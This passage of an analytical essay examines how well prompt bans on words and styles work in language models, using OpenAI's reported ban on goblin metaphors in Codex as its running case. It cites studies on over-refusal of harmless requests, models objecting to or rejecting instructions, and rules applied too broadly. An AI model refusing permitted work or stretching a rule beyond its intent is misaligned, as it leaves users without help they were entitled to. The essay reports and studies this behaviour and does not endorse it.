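Freeburg's test of em dashes is closer to an ordinary writing habit. Four models wrote essays of about 1,000 words, first without restrictions, then with an instruction not to use markdown (headings, bullet points, bold text and similar formatting), and finally with "Do not use em dashes" added to that instruction. The numbers are em dashes per 1,000 words:

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
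|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| No markdown or em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The difference between the last two rows is the effect of naming the dash. Naming it reduced em dash use by 53 per cent in GPT-4.1 and 67 per cent in DeepSeek V3. It had little effect on the two models that reached zero, because they had nearly stopped using em dashes before the instruction named them. GPT-5.4 had rarely used them to begin with. The zeros show that these models can follow the instruction, but not that the ban would overcome a strong habit.

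Em dashes were more frequent in longer essays. In a smaller test with three topics, Freeburg asked for 5,000 words. GPT-4.1 used 14.03 em dashes per 1,000 words without restrictions and 6.97 when told not to use them, a reduction of about half, compared with two thirds in the shorter essays. Claude Opus 4.6 again used none once Freeburg ruled out markdown.

A ban can look more or less effective depending on whether a developer counts uses of the word or answers that comply. In the shorter essays, GPT-4.1 used two thirds fewer em dashes under the full set of instructions, but if the remaining dashes fell at random, only e^(−3.86), or about 2 per cent, of its 1,000-word essays would contain none, as the rule requires. For a rare word, the share of answers that comply will be high whether the ban works or not, because most answers don't contain the word even without a ban.

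*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested bans on words that are hard to avoid. Two open models played Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using the forbidden words listed on a card. These are usually the first words that come to mind, as "snow" might be for a card about skiing. The study used 194 Italian cards and also banned words that share a root with the forbidden ones.

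Without the ban, Google's small model Gemma-3-4B kept to the rules on 34.0 per cent of the cards, by luck. With the ban, it did so on 91.2 per cent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b went from 24.7 to 72.2 per cent when it answered directly, and reached 97.4 per cent when it could write out its reasoning first. In that last condition, it never used a forbidden word exactly as printed on the card, and all of its violations were words with the same root as a forbidden word.

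Human players followed the same strict rules in 82.1 per cent of the card descriptions they gave without preparation and 97.5 per cent of those they had time to think about. There were only about 40 descriptions of each kind, but they suggest that people, like language models, occasionally break the rules.

Candussio and colleagues also tried blocking the words during decoding. This worked better than the prompt for Gemma, with up to 98.5 per cent of descriptions following the rules. It worked worse than the prompt for gpt-oss-20b with reasoning, with at most 92.3 per cent following them, partly because the model more often gave away the word it was supposed to describe.

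The descriptions were often poor even when they followed the rules. Human guessers found the right word from 23 per cent of the descriptions written under a prompt ban, compared with 38 per cent of those written under a decoding-time ban. The researchers think the prompt made the models overcautious, so their descriptions gave too little information. This ruins a game of Taboo, but a programmer would lose much less if Codex left out a creature, because the rest of the explanation would still be there.

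In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) describe Lita, a chat companion they built on the open model Qwen3-Next-80B. Nine of their colleagues used it for about a month. During early trials, Lita was too poetic. A line telling it not to be poem-like did not help enough, so the developers replaced it with a list of banned expressions and worked examples, which they later refined.

The listed expressions then appeared in about 1 per cent of Lita's messages. They appeared in 17.4 per cent of the notes Lita wrote about itself, for which the prompt did not include the ban. The gap suggests that the ban had a strong effect, but the notes are not a fair control because reflective notes invite poetic language more than short chat messages do. The ban was less effective against punctuation. The list forbade ellipses, but 13.0 per cent of Lita's replies contained one.

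The wording of a rule can also affect how well models follow it. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found this for length limits. Across eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, answers had the right length 49.5 per cent of the time with "Answer using exactly N words" and 39.0 per cent with "Do not use more or fewer than N words". Negative wording alone does not explain the difference, since a double negative worked as well as the positive version. The study did not test forbidden words.

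### Long conversations

All these tests except the one with Lita looked at single answers, but a session with a coding assistant can run to dozens of steps. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models at six points in a conversation, using system prompts that contained both prohibitions and requirements. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the prohibitions in 73 per cent of trials at turn 5 but only 33 per cent at turn 16, while still meeting the requirements every time.

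These prohibitions were mostly security rules, such as never revealing passwords, but a ban on mentioning creatures is also a prohibition and may weaken in the same way. The result suggests that a developer can't check a ban by seeing whether the model still follows its other instructions, because the model might still format its answers correctly long after it has started mentioning goblins again.

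Gamage restored compliance by repeating the rules before the point where compliance usually broke down. Codex resends its instructions after each tool use, but the ban stays near the beginning of the text, and a growing history of commands and results separates it from the next answer.

Other tests found a smaller decline. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark with 50-turn conversations, models' accuracy in following a single rule given in the first turn gradually fell by up to 12 per cent, but was still fairly high at the end. The drop was larger when new rules kept being added, though that setup is less like a fixed developer prompt.

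*StateWise* (2026) reports that the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed 89 per cent of its current rules on the first turn of a conversation and 65 per cent on the eighth. An added instruction to write down the current rules before each answer made compliance worse. The model's lists left out some rules and included others that nobody had given it. A larger model might do better, but a developer should test such a reminder before relying on it.

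### What this means for a rare metaphor

Rana's formula describes one-word answers to questions that the forbidden word fits. It was not meant for a word that might turn up anywhere in a long explanation, as GPT-5.5's goblins do. The formula never goes below 5 per cent, even for a word with a baseline probability of zero. If a creature appeared in one of every 1,000 answers without a ban, the formula would predict a violation rate of about 5 per cent with the ban, which is 50 times higher.

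Rana's test was also harder in one respect. A model that may not say "Paris" has no other good one-word answer to a question about the capital of France, so it has to answer badly to obey the ban. Codex can call a bug intermittent, or just a bug, and the answer may improve. I expect a ban to work better when the model has easy alternatives, although none of these studies tested that directly.

However, the word is rare only on average over all answers, and it may be much more likely at particular points. If GPT-5.5 has already written "a little perf", the next word may well be "gremlin". At that point the ban has to suppress a word with a high baseline probability, as in Rana's hardest prompts. The ban might work earlier, by making the model less likely to start the metaphor, but a one-word test can't measure that.

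The priming result is relevant because Rana's low-probability words are the closest match in frequency to a rare metaphor. In 62 of those 1,004 prompts, or about 6 per cent, the model's most likely answer was the banned word. Each word was a sensible answer to the question, so the ban may have worked as a hint. This is less likely to happen in Codex, because a raccoon is not a sensible answer to a question about a database error. It could still happen with a creature that GPT-5.5 would hardly ever have mentioned if the ban had not included it.

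The results for Lita and for em dashes are a better guide than Rana's percentages because those tests involved style habits and longer text. They suggest that the goblin ban probably removes most of the creatures but not all, and that it may work less well late in a long session. This is a guess, since nobody has publicly tested the model in this way, and the results for GPT-4.1 show that even a large commercial model can keep half of a habit.

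Even a very effective ban will leave some uses of the word "goblin" for users to see. Suppose 1 per cent of a coding assistant's answers contain the word, and a programmer reads 50 answers a day. Without a ban, the chance of seeing it at least once in a day is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. A ban that removes it from nine out of ten of the affected answers lowers this to about 5 per cent. Over 20 working days, however, the programmer still has a 63 per cent chance of seeing the word, and may well post a screenshot as proof that the ban doesn't work.

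## Whether the habit returns in another form

A screenshot of a goblin shows that a ban failed in one answer. A ban can also fail without a single forbidden word, because the model may keep the habit and express it differently. Suppose that GPT-5.5, with no ban, would have told a programmer "A goblin keeps eating your cache entries." With a ban on goblins, it might write one of these instead:

- "An imp keeps eating your cache entries." This is a synonym, or close to one.
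- "A raccoon keeps eating your cache entries." The animal is different but the image is related, since some creature is still stealing the data.
- "Your cache has a midnight snacking problem." The creature has gone, but the rhetorical move is the same: a joke that turns a technical fault into a character.
- "I'm not allowed to say what keeps eating your cache entries." The answer comments on the ban, and the reader may now wonder what it forbids.

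OpenAI's full line forbids "other animals or creatures", so it covers the imp and the raccoon. The snacking joke in the last answer names no creature, so that answer arguably obeys the line, although it may be the most annoying of the four.

How much a replacement habit matters depends on what users were complaining about. OpenAI first looked into verbal tics because users found GPT-5.1 oddly overfamiliar. A programmer who is only tired of goblins would be content with the snacking joke, but one who finds the assistant too familiar would still have the same complaint.

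The forms of a rhetorical move are also much harder to list than those of a word. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examines one such move, playing down one idea to assert another, in research papers on language technology. It counts "rather than" and seven other constructions that do this, including "instead of", "not X but Y" and "it's not X, it's Y". The paper does not estimate how many cases its search patterns miss. A developer who banned "rather than" would leave the model at least seven other ways to make the same move, and probably more.

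If raccoons appear in answers after a ban on goblins, the model may have mentioned them just as often before, or the ban may have made them more common. The difference matters to the developer, though not to the user. If the raccoons are part of a wider habit that was already there, adding them to the ban may be enough to stop it. If the ban on goblins made raccoons more common, banning raccoons may make something else more common in turn. To distinguish the two cases, the developer needs to compare how often raccoons appear in answers to the same requests with and without the ban on goblins.

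### Banned concepts inside the model

The study by Ramnauth and Scassellati is the most detailed attempt to find out what happens to a concept when a model avoids its name. They chose 17 concepts, including white bears, knives, passwords and self-harm, and wrote eight prompts for each that might bring the concept to mind. Each prompt came in five versions. For white bears, one prompt was "Describe an arctic environment", and the versions differed in what followed:

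1. nothing;
2. a request to include a white bear;
3. a direct ban, "Do not mention white bear";
4. an indirect ban, which told the model not to mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions;
5. an unrelated ban, "Do not mention flowers".

This gave 680 prompts. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta.

To look for the concept inside the model, Ramnauth and Scassellati used linear probes. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

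f(h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* holds the weights, *b* is a constant and σ is the logistic function. The researchers fit the weights to examples whose answers they already know. For white bears, these included a sentence about a white bear crossing a frozen landscape and a matching one about a seal on a frozen shoreline. A high score on a new text means its hidden state resembles those produced by texts about white bears.

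On examples outside their training data, the probes scored a text with the concept higher than a text without it about 92 per cent of the time, using an average over all the tokens.

The probes could still easily detect banned concepts. On the tokens associated with the concept, the average probe score at layer 4 was 0.07 with no instruction, 0.88 with the direct ban and 0.87 with the request to include the concept. At the last layer, the scores were 0.26, 0.85 and 0.87.

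On its own, this is not very surprising. The words "white bear" are in the prompt, and a probe trained to detect white bears detects them. The indirect ban was meant to deal with this objection, because it never names the concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati used only indirect bans when they repeated the probing on two other small models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The scores below are averages over all layers:

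| Model | No instruction | Indirect ban | Request to include the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

The pattern is the same in all three models, so it is not specific to Llama. But the indirect ban only partly answers the objection, because the model can still learn about the polar bear from an instruction that describes a large white arctic mammal.

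In all three models, the request to include the concept left a stronger trace than the indirect ban, contrary to the white-bear analogy. There were exceptions at some layers. When the probe read only the last token, its score at layer 3 was 0.67 for the direct ban, 0.37 for the request to include the concept, and 0.39 for prompts with no instruction. This may simply be because the ban's last token is closer to the word that the probe detects. In the sample prompts, "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept, while the request ends with "in the description".

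On average, Llama's attention gave the banned concept's tokens slightly less weight under a direct ban than under a request to include the concept, although some attention heads in the middle layers gave them more.

A probe also can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Codex could represent goblins internally throughout a session without any effect on its explanations, and the effect on the text is what matters for a style ban.

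### Whether the banned concept changes the text

Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore also examined Llama's answers. They counted how many named the concept and scored how close each answer was to it in meaning:

| Instruction | Answers analysed | Named the concept | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 408 | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Request to include it | 408 | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| Direct ban | 375 | 0% | 0.284 |
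| Indirect ban | 380 | 0% | 0.282 |
| Unrelated ban | 408 | 12.3% | 0.299 |

The direct ban at first appeared to remove the word completely but not the concept. In matched prompts, answers under the ban were 0.012 closer to the concept than answers with no instruction (95 per cent confidence interval 0.003 to 0.021). The effect size was d = 0.23, so the average difference was a little under a quarter of the standard deviation of the differences. If those differences are normally distributed, the answer under the ban was closer to the concept in about 59 per cent of pairs. Asking the model to include the concept had an effect ten times as large.

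The zero can't show that the bans eliminated mentions of the forbidden concept because, according to the methods section, the analyses of the bans leave out answers that name it. The table has 33 fewer answers for the direct ban than for the condition with no instruction, and 28 fewer for the indirect ban. If all 33 are missing because they named the concept, the direct ban reduced mentions only from 10.0 to 8.1 per cent. Some may be missing for another reason, so the true rate under the direct ban is between zero and 8.1 per cent.

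The exclusion also affects the similarity scores, because the other conditions kept answers that named the concept. Those answers probably scored high, so removing them would lower the average for prompts with no instruction and widen the gap of 0.012. The reported drift may therefore be an underestimate.

In matched prompts, answers written under an unrelated ban, "Do not mention flowers", were closer to white bears by 0.0115 than answers written under "Do not mention white bear". Taken at face value, this suggests that banning white bears left the text further from them than banning flowers did.

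But this gap could easily come from the exclusion as well. Asking the model to include the concept raised the share of answers naming it by 38.3 percentage points and the mean similarity by 0.120. If naming the concept explained the whole increase, an answer that named it would score about 0.31 higher than one that did not. The 12.3 per cent of answers that named it under the unrelated ban would then add almost 0.04 to that condition's mean, more than three times the gap. This estimate is crude and probably too high, but it shows that the result could change direction if the same rule applied to every condition.

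The unrelated ban raised the similarity by 0.024 compared with no instruction, although the share of answers naming the concept rose by only 2.3 points. Telling the model not to mention flowers seems to have moved the text towards white bears. Perhaps any such instruction makes the model keep more closely to the obvious features of the scene. If so, part of the drift under a direct ban may have nothing to do with the banned concept.

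Ramnauth and Scassellati have published their code and raw results, so others can repeat the comparison, applying one rule to all five conditions. Until somebody does, their evidence that a banned concept leaks into the text is weak.

Their examples do show what such a leak might look like. When told not to mention self-harm, the models often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care. Many of the banned concepts also fitted their prompts, as polar bears fit the Arctic, so related ideas were bound to appear. A database error has no such connection with goblins, so Codex can explain one without mentioning goblins or anything related to them.

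### Measurements after style bans

Studies of style bans are closer to the goblin case, but most of them count only the banned expression. The chat companion Lita is an exception, because Ikeda and Ishikawa also counted words that its ban on poetic expressions did not list. The extra words were sensory ones, such as words for sounds:

| Text | Contained a listed expression | Sensory words per 1,000 characters |
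|---|---|---|
| Lita's replies (ban in prompt) | 1.1% | 5.35 |
| Messages that Lita started (ban in prompt) | 0.9% | 5.46 |
| Lita's notes about itself (no ban) | 17.4% | 10.62 |
| Users' messages | 0.0% | 2.50 |

Lita had almost stopped using the listed expressions, but it used sensory words about twice as often as its users did. One user wrote that Lita had a strong fixation on sound, and most users agreed with the statement that it was sensitive to sound and rhythm.

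The sensory words look like a leftover from a wider habit. If the ban had pushed Lita's poetry into them, they should be more common in the chat, where the ban applied, but they were about half as common there as in the notes. The notes are an imperfect control here too, because the chat prompt also told Lita to be casual and brief. A cleaner test would use the same chat prompt without the list of banned expressions. Ikeda and Ishikawa also chose the sensory categories after the study, following a user's criticism, so they looked where someone had already spotted a problem. They conclude only that a model can obey a list of banned words without changing its style.

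At least one paper reports a measured increase. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) mainly covers names that models overuse in stories, but it also examines stock openings. Instructions against overused names or clichés in general mostly didn't change the openings, but in one case tested, an instruction against clichés raised the openings' concentration from 32.5 to 53.8 per cent.

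That could be displacement, where a model that has to avoid its favourite phrases falls back on a familiar way to start a story. It could also be a simple failure to follow the instruction, which should have covered stock openings because they are clichés. The paper gives this case as an example of an instruction making matters worse, so it is not a typical result. It is still a good reason to check for related habits after adding a ban, since a search for character names would have missed the stock opening.

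A developer can also ban the rhetorical move itself. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) tested this on a figure of speech that rejects one description and replaces it with a stronger one, as in "It's not a delay. It's a disaster." Three sizes of Claude model (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) wrote 72 Italian texts, half with a one-line instruction that told the model to write affirmatively and avoid the pattern, and gave three examples of it.

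The ban reduced the rhetorical figure by 72 per cent in speeches and 70 per cent in arguments. The drop in promotional texts was 48 per cent, but that result was less certain. Sonnet and Opus stopped using the figure altogether, while Haiku still used it about half as often as before. So at least some models can follow a ban on a pattern that has no fixed vocabulary. However, the drop does not show what the models wrote instead. They may have made plain statements, which was the aim, or found another way to sound dramatic.

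The same gap limits the em dash experiments. When Freeburg banned em dashes, the models still had to join their clauses somehow, and the published rates do not show whether semicolons, colons or brackets became more common. Switching to semicolons may satisfy a reader who dislikes em dashes, but it would not help one who dislikes long, interrupted sentences.

In Freeburg's results, at least, banning headings and bullet points did not lead models to use more em dashes instead. Freeburg believes that this formatting and em dashes come from the same habit of structuring text, so if the ban had pushed that habit into punctuation, em dashes should have become more common. Eight of the twelve models used fewer em dashes under the ban, and two used none with or without it. The other two, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used slightly more, which Freeburg attributes to chance.

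A banned habit is more likely to return in another form when the model still has to express the same idea. In the Taboo game studied by Candussio and colleagues, a model that can't use the word "snow" still has to convey "skiing", so it needs a paraphrase. Software that blocks words can also force a replacement. The tool in *Antislop* (2025) backs up when the model starts a banned phrase and tries another continuation. A prompt ban on goblins lets Codex drop the metaphor altogether, so it has less need for a substitute.

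User reports add little to these measurements. Wu and colleagues collected public comments on current models up to October 2026. One Reddit user found the prose of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, fresher and less formulaic after using it for about two days with prompts against stock phrases, but did not share the prompts. In a discussion of Grok 4.7, people complained about recurring words, forced rhythm and strained metaphors. These anecdotes can suggest what to look for, but nobody knows how many answers the users read or what the models would have written under other instructions.

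### Answers that comment on the ban

Models may mention their hidden instructions. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses nine search patterns to find text that acknowledges a ban on phrases, such as a remark about avoiding "forbidden phrases". A developer could run a similar search on an assistant's answers, since a search for a banned word such as "goblin" would miss most of these remarks.

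The nearest figures on how often this happens come from a different kind of instruction. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave six models 100 prompts that told them to keep considerations of values out of their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 did the task but objected to the instruction in 17 cases, and GPT-5 did so in 5. The other four models never did. Opus 4.7 rejected the request outright in 8 cases and GPT-5 in 16. Five other models labeled each answer without knowing which model had written it, and the most common label was used.

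These models objected to an instruction that conflicted with their training in values. A ban on raccoon metaphors gives them much less to object to, so open protests are probably rare. A joke about the ban seems more likely from a model with a playful style, particularly if the user brings up goblins first.

### Why OpenAI's ban names so many creatures

Someone who reads the goblin line might imagine that OpenAI banned goblins, then banned raccoons when the model switched to them, and kept adding animals until it resorted to the general phrase "other animals or creatures".

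OpenAI reports finding raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. The model learned from that data before anyone gave it the Codex instructions, so these creatures were already part of the same habit, and a ban in those instructions can't have introduced them.

OpenAI does not explain the phrase "other animals or creatures", but probably added it to cover creatures missing from its list of six, such as imps and badgers. A developer can't foresee every substitute the model might use. The phrase is therefore better read as a precaution than as evidence that OpenAI had seen the model switch to other creatures.

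The same caution applies to Anthropic's instructions for Claude Opus 5, which at first banned three words and by the end of October also discouraged several sentence patterns. The dates of these changes don't show whether Claude adopted the patterns after the words were banned, or used them from the beginning and readers complained about the most obvious habits first.

OpenAI has published no figures on what, if anything, replaced GPT-5.5's goblins in Codex. Evidence from other models suggests that remnants of the wider habit are more likely than a surge of new creatures. The prompt line already covers every animal, so those remnants would mostly be jokes like the one about the snacking cache.

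## Wording a ban so that it does not reach too far

OpenAI's line is broad enough to interfere with useful answers, because programmers use many animal and creature names as technical terms. Suppose a user asks Codex why a server's process list is full of entries that do nothing. They are probably zombie processes, the standard name for programs that have finished but still have an entry in the list. A model that took the ban literally would describe them without using the name, and the user would not know what to look up.

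OpenAI has not published a test of whether GPT-5.5 makes this kind of mistake. The wording does show where mistakes are most likely.

### The goblin line, part by part

"Never" suggests an absolute rule, but the end of the sentence allows exceptions, so the model has to use judgement every time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, written for the same model, advises developers to keep words like "never" for safety rules, required output fields and actions that should never happen. For judgement calls, it recommends decision rules, which tell the model how to choose. By that advice, a creature ban with an exception should not start with "never". However, the guide's examples of judgement calls, such as when to search or ask a question, don't include style.

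OpenAI wanted to stop metaphors, so "talk about" is an odd choice of verb. A model that calls a bug a goblin is talking about the bug. Read strictly, the rule allows that metaphor and forbids discussing goblins, which nobody had complained about. GPT-5.5 can probably work out the intended meaning, since there is no other obvious reason to forbid ogres and pigeons in a programming tool. The verb also leaves it unclear whether the rule covers code. Codex writes variable names and comments as well as answers, and a class named "CacheGremlin" might annoy a programmer more than a joke in the chat, because the name stays in the project.

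The six named creatures are the clearest part of the line, and a tester can easily search for them. But naming a word can occasionally make the model more likely to use it, as happened in some of Rana's one-word tests.

The phrase "other animals or creatures" has no clear limit, so it works only if the model ignores much of what it literally covers. Taken literally, it covers a computer mouse, a canary release (releasing software to a few users first), and the rubber duck that programmers explain problems to. It also covers users, since people are animals, though nobody expects Codex to stop mentioning them.

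The exception applies when a creature is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". There is a good argument for this strict wording, since "unless relevant" alone could let the model use a metaphor about a goblin eating the cache, because it describes the bug the user asked about. The two adverbs make that harder to justify, but they also make it harder for someone who needs the word to use the exception, since few things in a long programming task are absolutely relevant to the original request.

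### Four tasks that need the words

The table shows two requests on each of four subjects. A correct answer to either request must use the word in the last column, but only one of the two requests contains that word.

| Subject | Request with the word | Request without it | Word needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph database | "Fix this Gremlin query." | "Which query language does this code use?" | Gremlin |
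| Moderation | "Improve our troll filter." | "Suggest labels for abusive comments." | Trolling |
| Web security | "Is this server open to the Raccoon attack?" | "Which known attacks is this server open to?" | Raccoon |
| Game | "Why won't the goblin load?" | "Why does level two crash?" | Goblin |

The exception clearly covers the requests that contain the word, because the user brought it up. A strict reader would wrongly forbid the word in the other four, because a general question about attacks does not make raccoons relevant, let alone absolutely and unambiguously so.

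In three of the four subjects, the word does not refer to a creature. The Gremlin language works with graph databases, which store items and the links between them. Moderators call people trolls if they post to provoke others. The Raccoon attack, which researchers disclosed in 2020, uses tiny differences in a server's response time to break some connections protected by older versions of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A model that applies the ban by meaning would not need the exception for these uses, but one that reacts to the word itself would. The exception depends on relevance and doesn't mention words with a second sense.

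The game does contain a goblin, and Codex might find in the error log that the program crashed because a file named goblin.png was missing. The goblin is then relevant to the crash, even though the user asked only about level two. If the model judges relevance by the query alone, it may report that "an image file" is missing and leave the user to find out which one.

Some of these mistakes are more serious than others. The game's developer would notice the vague answer and ask again, but someone who received an incomplete list of attacks might never know that anything was missing. Teachers often introduce inheritance in Python with a Dog class based on an Animal class, but the model could use cars and vehicles instead and the student would lose nothing.

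### Rules that reached too far

In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) gave models one-sentence feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". They found that when the feedback was simply in the prompt, models also applied it where it was irrelevant. The emoji sentence already states when it applies, so adding a well-written exception to a ban may not prevent over-application.

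Researchers sorted test requests into three groups. In one example, the feedback was to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone. "Write a basic Queue class in Python" is in scope, so the answer should change. "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" is out of scope. They call "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" near-scope because it mentions Python but doesn't request code. A developer can build the same groups for a creature ban. A question about a cache bug is in scope, a question about French history is out of scope, and a query written in Gremlin, the graph query language, is near-scope.

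Stephan and colleagues also trained models to apply feedback more selectively. Their method, C3PO, minimises a sum of three losses, which are measures of error:

L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near-scope)

The first term trains the model to prefer answers that follow the feedback over its original answers. The other two, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, train it to keep giving its original answers where the feedback doesn't apply. Stephan and colleagues report that C3PO reduced over-application by 30 per cent compared with putting the feedback in the prompt, and followed the feedback about as well where it applied. A developer who can only edit the prompt can't use this method.

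In tests of existing approaches on models from early 2024, a model that followed feedback closely where it applied also tended to change its answers more where it did not apply. Newer models may be better at telling the cases apart. But if the pattern still holds, a ban that suppresses goblins very well is more likely to affect near-scope requests than one that works half the time.

A well-documented recent case is a length limit in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot, which made it better at hard problems but used more tokens. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on 16 April 2026 the company added a system prompt instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

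Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and seen no decline in its evaluations. After users complained about Claude Code's quality, it ran a broader set, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Two other changes had caused many of the complaints, so the 3 per cent drop measures the harm better than the volume of complaints does. But the figure comes from one evaluation, and Anthropic says the instruction hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes".

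The exception for tasks that need more detail did not prevent the damage. It applied only to the limit on final responses, not to the limit on text between tool calls. The model may have used that text to work out what to do next, though Anthropic does not explain the drop. The instruction also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic wrote it while preparing for Opus 4.7. The company now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and has told its developers to apply model-specific instructions only to the model they are meant for.

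A ban on creatures should do less harm than a length limit, because the model can still explain a bug at whatever length it needs. But testing could easily miss the harm it does cause. A company with far more evaluations than most developers missed the length limit's harm for weeks because its usual evaluations didn't reveal it, and a general coding test would be just as unlikely to include the Raccoon attack.

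Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes another rule that was too broad. Claude Code's prompt used to tell the model to write no comments in code by default and never to write multi-paragraph docstrings, the notes that explain what a function does. Anthropic knew this was wrong for some requests, such as when very complex code needed a long explanation or the user preferred one. It accepted those errors because older models would otherwise have written many incorrect comments. Developers may reasonably make the same choice when a model's habit is bad enough, provided they know which users will get worse results.

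Rules written for an older model can also become too broad for a newer one. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives a sample instruction against excessive bullet points and bold text, then warns that Claude Fable 5.1 already uses less formatting than earlier models, so the instruction can remove structure that the content needs.

An analogy from safety training suggests that a single word can matter more than the request around it. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless requests that models refused and replaced the word that seemed most responsible for each refusal with a synonym. Across eight open models, the refusal rate fell by between 3 and 28 percentage points, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points.

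Zhang and colleagues also tried adding words they expected to reassure a model, including words from educational, professional and fictional settings. None of these groups clearly reduced refusals, but words such as "poetic" and "whimsical" did. Developers could be similarly wrong about which wording will get a model to apply an exception. However, the models in the study refused because of their training rather than a ban in a prompt, and the largest had 27 billion parameters. Codex would also be more likely to leave out the word "Raccoon" than to refuse a security review.

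### Four ways to word the rule

The same rule against creature metaphors can be worded in several ways. The table gives an example of each and the mistakes a strict reader would make.

| Approach | Example | Likely mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Name the word | "Do not use the words 'goblin' or 'gremlin'." | Leaves out the Gremlin language and goblin.png |
| Name a category | "Do not mention animals or creatures." | Leaves out goblin.png, the Dog class and zombie processes |
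| Describe the style | "Explain faults in plain technical terms and call each component by its name." | Leaves out none of these, but may let goblins through |
| Give a condition and an example | "Do not use creatures as metaphors. Keep existing names, such as the Gremlin query language." | Leaves out a metaphor that the user asked for |

The most direct evidence that a ban suppresses a habit comes from prompts that name exactly what to avoid. Freeburg's test named em dashes, and the list of expressions in Lita's prompt worked where a general request not to be poem-like had not. Neither test checked whether the models also avoided the banned items when they needed them. A sample prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* names individual words, among them "delve", "foster" and "leverage". Most applications can do without these, but an assistant for social workers has to write about foster care, and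 one for bankers has to write about leverage in the sense of borrowing. OpenAI calls them "slop words", which suggests that it objects to their use as filler, and it tells developers to evaluate the prompts with their own model and workload.

Naming only a category keeps "goblin" out of the prompt, but there is little evidence that this works. The indirect bans that Ramnauth and Scassellati tested gave much the same results as their direct ones, but each indirect ban described a single concept, much narrower than "animals or creatures". When *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* tested instructions against clichés in general, stock openings mostly stayed the same. A category ban can therefore block words that some people need and still be too vague to stop the habit.

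In its prompting guide, Anthropic advises developers to tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do, for example by asking for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs" rather than forbidding markdown. The guide includes no measurements to support this advice, and its own sample formatting instruction contains both "DO NOT" and "NEVER". In the length-limit study by Zhan and colleagues, a double negative worked as well as a positive instruction, which gives the advice little support. The preference for positive wording currently rests mostly on prompt writers' experience.

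Anthropic replaced Claude Code's rules against comments and docstrings with an instruction to write code that "reads like the surrounding code", with matching comments, names and conventions. Unlike the old rules, this instruction works both for projects with long docstrings and for projects with none. Anthropic removed over 80 per cent of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models and found no measurable loss in its coding evaluations. This suggests that those models did not need most of the old rules, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the new instruction, and coding evaluations might not detect an irritating style.

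A description of the desired style should address what the model was using "goblin" for. Gizmodo reproduced a Google employee's search of his chat logs, which showed that an assistant running on GPT-5.5 had used "goblin" several times in one day, apparently in place of a word like "thingy". If that use is typical, telling the model to call each component by its name replaces "goblin" with a more useful word. The same instruction also requires the model to write "Gremlin" when that is the name of the language.

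A style description may not stop a playful model from using creature metaphors, because they can seem to fit the description. Codex's prompt also includes an instruction to match the tone of the final answer to the model's personality, and a goblin metaphor might seem to suit a whimsical personality. A developer who wants no creature metaphors at all probably has to mention them in the prompt.

An instruction that states a condition and gives an example can both forbid the metaphor and protect the name. Anthropic describes examples as one of the most reliable ways to steer Claude's format, tone and structure, and recommends varying them so that the model doesn't learn an accidental pattern. For instance, if every permitted name in a rule about creatures were the name of a programming language, the model might still avoid the filename goblin.png. The test in *Artificial Epanorthosis* also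 used examples and greatly reduced the use of a figure of speech, but it had no version without examples for comparison.

Anthropic's advice on examples is not entirely consistent. In its article on the newest Claude models, Anthropic warns that examples of how to use a tool restrict the model to a narrow set of approaches. Both this warning and the prompting guide's advice may be correct, because the guide's advice is about the form of answers. A style rule is closer to the guide's case, but one or two examples are probably enough for something as simple as a creature metaphor.

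Codex's instructions already contain a ban with examples, a rule against platitudes that appears just before the second copy of the goblin line. The rule includes templates of the sentences it forbids, such as a promise to do one thing and not another. These templates show the model what kind of sentence the developer dislikes. The goblin line lists six nouns, so the model has to infer that the problem is the metaphor.

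### Reasons and emphasis

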